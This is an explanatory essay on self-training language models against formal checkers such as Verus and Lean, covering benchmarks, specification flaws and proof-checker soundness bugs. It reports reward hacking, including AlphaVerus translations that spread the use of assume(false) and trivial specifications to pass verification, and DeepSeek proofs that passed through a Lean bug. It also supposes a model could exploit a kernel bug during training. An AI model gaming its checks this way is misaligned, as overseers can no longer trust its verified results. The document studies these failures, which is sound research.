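A Verus program consists of a specification, Rust code, and annotations that help Verus prove that the code meets the specification. Wilf and colleagues give the example of a function that finds the largest number in a list. The *precondition*, which says what inputs are allowed, is that the list isn't empty. The two *postconditions*, which say what the output must satisfy, are that no number in the list is larger than the result and that the result is in the list. Without the second postcondition, the function could meet the specification by returning some enormous number every time.

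The code goes through the list and stores the largest number so far. To prove that this works, Verus needs a *loop invariant*, a statement that stays true throughout the loop. Here the invariant is that the stored number is in the part of the list already covered and that nothing in that part is larger. Verus must then prove three things.

1. The invariant is true at the start, when the code has covered only the first number.
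2. If it is true after i numbers, it is still true after i + 1.
3. Once the code has covered the whole list, the invariant implies both postconditions.

This is a proof by induction, so it holds for lists of any length. Verus turns each of the three claims into a logical formula and passes it to an *SMT solver*, a program that searches for a counterexample or proves none exists.

Verus therefore relies on more software than Lean's kernel does, including the solver and the translation into formulas. Wilf and colleagues call its guarantee sound "up to the trusted computing base", the standard term for everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. Solvers do have bugs, and TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes one in a popular solver that could have invalidated proofs about cryptographic programs.

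A proof also guarantees nothing about software outside it. A programmer writing at kirancodes.me (2026) tested a compression library that contains verified Lean code and found two bugs. One was a memory error in the Lean runtime, which runs compiled Lean programs. The other was in a part of the library's archive-reading code that no specification covered.

### Propose, Solve, Verify

Wilf and colleagues built a self-training loop around Verus and a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct. They started mainly from Dafny2Verus, a set of 274 problems. It came from the system in *AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024), which translates programs from Dafny, an older language for verified programming.

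1. The model being trained, called the solver, writes ten programs with proof annotations for each specification.
2. Verus accepts or rejects each one. A specification counts as easy if Verus accepts at least 80% of the attempts, medium from 20% to 80%, hard below 20%, and impossible if it accepts none.
3. The team fine-tunes the original model on the accepted programs.
4. A second model, the proposer, sees 12 specifications with their difficulty labels, three from each class, and writes new ones at a requested difficulty. The team never fine-tunes the proposer. Only the examples in its prompt change.
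5. The system removes duplicates and malformed specifications and adds the rest to the pool.

The table gives the share of problems solved on the first attempt, averaged over five runs with different random seeds. The versions of MBPP and HumanEval used here have formal specifications, and a solution counts only if Verus accepts it. In the first three rows, any training used the benchmark's own specifications but no human-written solutions. In the last two rows, it used only Dafny2Verus.

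| Method | Dafny2Verus | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with 50 examples, no training | 24.1% | 6.5% | 7.2% |
| Expert iteration, no new specifications | 34.5% | 3.8% | 5.6% |
| Propose, Solve, Verify | 65.6% | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| Expert iteration, trained on Dafny2Verus | – | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Propose, Solve, Verify, trained on Dafny2Verus | – | 25.3% | 16.2% |

Standard errors for Propose, Solve, Verify were between 1.0 and 2.5 points, so the improvement is much larger than the sampling error. The full loop also did more than make the model more consistent, since it solved 80.1% of Dafny2Verus problems when given ten attempts at each, while expert iteration and prompting both solved 63.4%.

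The model solved 42.3% of Dafny2Verus problems on the first attempt when the team spread 1,000 new specifications over five rounds, compared with 21.0% when the team used them all at once. Raising the number per round from 4,000 to 32,000 increased the score from 59.5% to 74.3%. But the same increase did not improve the HumanEval score when training started from Dafny2Verus (14.4% and 14.3%).

The difficulty labels had a modest effect. The solver's pass rate averaged 55% on specifications meant to be easy and 36% on those meant to be hard, and the two groups' pass rates overlapped a lot. Removing the labels lowered the average score across all benchmarks from 43.3% to 40.9%. Giving the proposer the same examples every time lowered it more, to 38.7%, because the proposer then repeated itself more often.

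### How much the verification contributed

Wilf and colleagues also trained on every program the solver wrote, whether or not Verus accepted it. First-attempt accuracy fell from 65.6% to 31.8% on Dafny2Verus, from 25.3% to 11.3% on MBPP and from 16.2% to 7.8% on HumanEval.

The experiment compares verification with no filter, not with unit tests, which would also have removed many of the wrong programs. Good tests in place of Verus would probably have produced some of the 34-point difference on Dafny2Verus, but the experiment didn't measure how much.

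Adding a run with unit tests wouldn't settle it either. The benchmarks require a program whose proof annotations satisfy Verus, and unit tests don't check the annotations. A model trained with tests would score badly on these benchmarks even if the tests caught every wrong program. A fairer experiment would be to train one model with each kind of checker and then count wrong programs with a third method, such as a large set of trusted tests.

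### Correct programs that Verus rejects

If the solver writes a correct function for finding the largest number but leaves out the loop invariant, Verus can't complete the proof and rejects the function. Some false negatives are unavoidable because Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no general method of analyzing programs can be both sound and complete. Adding the right annotations can get a rejected program accepted, but the model has to find them.

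Wilf and colleagues chose expert iteration over GRPO because of such rejections. They didn't test GRPO, and it might have worked. With an FPR of zero, J is positive whenever Verus accepts any correct solutions, and false negatives in the arithmetic experiments mostly just delayed learning. It's also debatable whether rejecting the function is an error, since the task was to write both a program and a proof. A subtler risk is that the model would learn to prefer algorithms that are easy to verify, for example by choosing a simple sorting method over a faster one that is harder to prove correct.

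The problem is smaller in Lean, where the solution to a theorem is the proof itself. The kernel can check a complete proof, and most false negatives come from limits on time and memory.

### Self-training on theorems

In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) used one model as both prover and conjecturer. The conjecturer takes a theorem that the prover has already proved and writes a related statement. In one example, it started from the theorem that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1, and wrote the statement that 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ for every whole number n ≥ 1.

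The prover makes 32 attempts at each new statement and at each unproved statement from an existing dataset. It trains on the proofs that Lean accepts, except those of statements that it proves at least half the time. The conjecturer trains on the statements that the prover proved at least once but in at most a quarter of its attempts. Dong and Ma also filter out long, contrived statements with short proofs, and favor statements that resemble the dataset's unproved ones so that the conjecturer doesn't stick to one topic.

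The new statements give the prover correct proofs to learn from. In a version of the experiment with Isabelle, another proof assistant, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at the dataset's unproved statements were correct, but at least 47% of the conjecturer's statements had at least one correct proof.

After 241 million attempts in Lean, the system had proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, a dataset of about 89,000 statements. The previous best, from expert iteration with a different model, was 13.2%. On miniF2F, a benchmark of high-school competition problems, the final model proved 65.0% with 3,200 attempts per problem, compared with 54.9% for a DeepSeek model trained by reinforcement learning from the same starting point.

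Self-play between a conjecturer and a prover can be unstable even when the proof checker is sound. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) notes that STP's statements still tend to cluster around a few topics and that training can become unstable as the data change. There is also little theory to guide this kind of training. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) points out that most self-play theory concerns opponents in a game, whereas a conjecturer and a prover cooperate.

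AlphaProof, the best-known system of this kind, combines a language model with AlphaZero, a reinforcement learning algorithm that mastered board games. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that its AI system scored 28 of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, one point short of a gold medal. According to Nature Asia (2025), AlphaProof trained on 80 million statements that software had translated into formal language, and it solved four of the six Olympiad problems together with AlphaGeometry, a separate geometry system.

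Later systems solve more than 90% of miniF2F. *Goedel-Prover-V2*, a 2026 conference paper, reports 90.4% for a 32-billion-parameter model that trained on synthetic problems of increasing difficulty and learned to correct its proofs using Lean's error messages. AlphaNeural lists 93.3% for OProver-32B with 32 attempts per problem, but only 11.3% on PutnamBench, which contains much harder problems from the Putnam, an American university contest. In December 2025, Zheng announced in *Seed Prover 1.5 proves 11 / 12 Putnam 2025 in 9 hours* that another system had solved 11 of the 12 problems in that year's contest.

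Engineer News (2026), a secondary source, reports that AlphaProof Nexus solved nine open problems posed by Paul Erdős and proved 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences. An answer-matching checker would be no use here, because unsolved problems have no answer key.

These scores show that training against a proof checker can produce strong results. They don't isolate the effect of soundness, since the systems also differ in size, data and number of attempts.

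### Specifications that permit the wrong program

Wilf and colleagues illustrate formal verification with a sorting specification that an empty output list satisfies. To rule out the empty list, the specification would also have to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

In an example from *AlphaVerus*, a function removes duplicates from a sorted list. Its specification has three postconditions: the output is strictly increasing, every number in the output comes from the input, and every number in the input appears in the output. A function that always returned an empty list would pass without the third condition, and one that added numbers missing from the input could pass without the second.

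Aggarwal and colleagues had to deal with false positives because their system writes the specifications as well as the programs. Llama 3.1 70B translates Dafny programs into Verus, and the accepted translations become examples in the prompts for the next round. The team filtered the translations in three ways.

- A list of rules rejects programs that use certain features of Verus, such as the command `assume(false)`. Developers use this command while debugging. It makes Verus take a contradiction as given, and anything follows from a contradiction, so any program passes.
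- A language model compares the translation with the Dafny original and rejects it if the two don't match.
- Another prompt asks the model for a trivial program that meets the specification, such as one that returns an empty list. If Verus accepts one, the system discards the specification.

The team then removed the filters and ran the loop on 100 programs. At first, only one translation used `assume(false)`, but soon all of them did, and the number of correct translations stopped rising. When the team blocked the command, the model switched to trivial specifications and a rarely used debugging feature that permits infinite loops. The bad translations spread through the prompts alone, without any fine-tuning.

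With the filters in place, the system translated about 45% of the 562 Dafny programs. A translation counted as faithful if it passed the filters, so that figure doesn't measure how many flawed specifications also passed them.

Searching for trivial programs also catches some flaws better than others. Suppose a specification says that a year is a leap year exactly when it is divisible by 4. Neither a function that always returns "yes" nor one that always returns "no" meets it, so the search would miss the flaw. Verus would prove the faulty leap-year function correct for every year and reject the right one, just as the shared-error test suite did. Catching this requires comparing the specification with what people meant. AlphaVerus has a Dafny program for comparison, but a model that invents its own tasks has no such reference and can write its own mistake into the specification, as the model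 that misread "at most n" did.

Propose, Solve, Verify invents its own tasks, and its filter for new specifications is much weaker. It checks a specification by attaching it to an empty function and having Verus accept, without proof, that the function complies. Verus would accept the function even if two postconditions contradicted each other, although Wilf and colleagues say the check also tests whether the specification is logically consistent.

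Contradictory postconditions do little harm, because no program that finishes can meet them and enter the training data. A contradictory *precondition*, such as requiring the input to be both above 5 and below 3, is worse because it leaves no valid inputs. Any program then passes, and the loop would label the task easy.

A specification that is merely too weak is less of a problem in this system. The solver receives only the formal text, so a program that empties the list is a correct answer to its task. The program would be a false positive if the specification were meant to express a request in English. The gains on MBPP and HumanEval, whose specifications the proposer didn't write, suggest that bad specifications didn't dominate training.

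### Statements translated into Lean

Mathematicians have found many mismatches between problems in ordinary language and their Lean versions. One miniF2F problem gives the second and fourth terms of a geometric sequence as 2 and 6, and asks which of five numbers is a possible first term. The common ratio r satisfies r² = 3, so the first term is 2/√3 or −2/√3. Only the negative value is among the five options. The Lean version requires a proof that the first term is one of the two values. Both versions are correct, but as *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) explains, neither is a translation of the other.

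The paper repairs the benchmark in two ways. In one revised version of this problem, the Lean statement includes the multiple-choice options, and in the other it doesn't. The translation models Herald and o4-mini both correctly translated the simpler version, without the options, but only o4-mini correctly translated the version with them.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of mathematical problems in Lean, sorts such mistakes by where they arise.

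| Source of the mistake | Example |
|---|---|
| Lean's syntax | Missing brackets change the meaning |
| Lean's definitions | For natural numbers, 2 − 5 is 0 |
| The translation | A condition is missing |
| The literature | A typo spreads as people repeat the problem |
| The original text | The problem as published contains an error |

Lean can't detect these translation errors, because a statement with the wrong meaning can still compile. *FormalAlign* (2024) shows five faulty translations of one problem, including one with a missing condition and one with a wrong constant. All five compiled without errors, and a standard measure of text similarity gave three of them a perfect score.

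For training, however, a wrong theorem is less harmful than a wrong answer key. Dong and Ma read 20 LeanWorkbook statements that their system had failed to prove. Sixteen were accurate translations, but 13 of the 20 were unprovable, often because the original problem had left out an assumption. The prover wasted its attempts on those 13, but a sound checker would not have accepted a wrong proof for it to learn from. If a mistranslated statement happens to be true, the model learns a valid proof of a different theorem. This may be why AlphaProof could use 80 million automatic translations, some of which were presumably wrong.

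Benchmark scores are affected more, because readers assume they measure performance on the original problems. *ProofGate* argues that reported scores mix up three questions: whether the proof is genuine, whether the formal statement matches the problem, and whether the statement is true only because its conditions contradict each other. It proposes checking each separately.

### Bugs in the proof checker

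*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) reported the surprising result that a 7-billion-parameter model had solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the 671-billion-parameter version had not, raising the combined total from 49 to 62 of 658. The smaller model often used certain commands for counting the elements of finite sets, and the paper presented this as a skill discovered through reinforcement learning.

Lean users soon found that some of the DeepSeek proofs were invalid. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, told the DeepSeek team that a bug in Lean had let through at least three proofs, one on miniF2F and two of the smaller model's Putnam solutions. InfoQ (2025) quotes Elliot Glazer, a mathematician at Epoch AI, who passed on a suspicion that the proofs contained a hidden "sorry" that the checking software didn't report.

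The bug was in Lean's front end, which reads the text of a proof and reports errors, not in the kernel. According to Rute, the team seemed to have relied only on a tool that passes proofs to Lean and returns its messages. So even a perfect kernel would not have helped, because the absence of an error message didn't mean the kernel had accepted a complete proof.

Three known cases don't show how much this affected training, or how many of the 13 extra solutions were real. But a trick that works on many theorems is the kind of systematic false positive that spread quickly in the arithmetic experiments.

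The kernel has had bugs too, and two came to light in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean (2026) fixed it on July 22 in version 4.32.1. The bug let a malicious program running inside Lean make the kernel accept any theorem, including false ones. Such programs could already do this in cruder ways. For proofs that may be dishonest, Lean recommends a separate tool, comparator, which this bug didn't affect.

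The second bug did get past comparator. According to the postmortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar used AI to help produce a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple rule for generating numbers, and published it on July 25. The disproof contained no "sorry", and Lean accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers had a fix within an hour.

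An independent checker called nanoda didn't have the same bug. But according to Lean (2026), nanoda had a different one, and Kumar showed how a single proof could exploit both. Running two checkers makes an accidental false positive very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a deliberate one.

AI helped to find one of these two bugs and to exploit the other, though nobody found either by training a model against Lean. A capable model might therefore find such a bug during training and could then "prove" any theorem, and the FPR could rise from almost zero to one. A developer can reduce the risk by restricting what code a proof may run, checking finished proofs in a separate process and keeping the checkers up to date.

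### The price of formal checking

The most immediate problem is that there is little material to start from. In late 2024, Aggarwal and colleagues counted fewer than ten public code repositories that used Verus, while there were millions of examples of ordinary Rust. Because of this shortage, their system translated programs from Dafny, and Wilf and colleagues had a model propose new specifications.

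Checking is also slow. In an early version of STP, Lean took twice as long to check the proofs as the model took to write them, until Dong and Ma began to favor proofs that Lean could check quickly. They also rejected any proof that needed more than 200 seconds or 15 gigabytes of memory, whether or not it was correct.

Verification also gives the model more work, because it has to write a proof as well as a program. Llama 3.1 70B solved 33% of the verified HumanEval functions with the full AlphaVerus system and 256 initial samples per function. The 3-billion-parameter model from Propose, Solve, Verify solved 25% within ten attempts. Even these short exercises were hard to verify, so a loop that keeps only verified programs will mostly collect simple ones. It's also unclear how much this training improves ordinary programming, since all the evaluations were in Verus.

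A formal specification is easiest to justify when it is much shorter than the solutions it checks. Two lines are enough to specify the largest number in a list, and a person can review them once, then use them to check a million programs. The same applies to an open conjecture that fits on one line but whose proof might run to hundreds of pages.

Many tasks don't have a specification like that. Nobody can specify in Verus what makes a web page pleasant to use, and the requests in the study of real software were often hard to state precisely even in English. Much of mathematics is also hard to state in a proof assistant. In a reply to Zheng, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard wrote that Lean's main library had only just made it possible to state the main result of his 30-year-old PhD thesis, and that he was still a long way from being able to state the main intermediate results in its proof.
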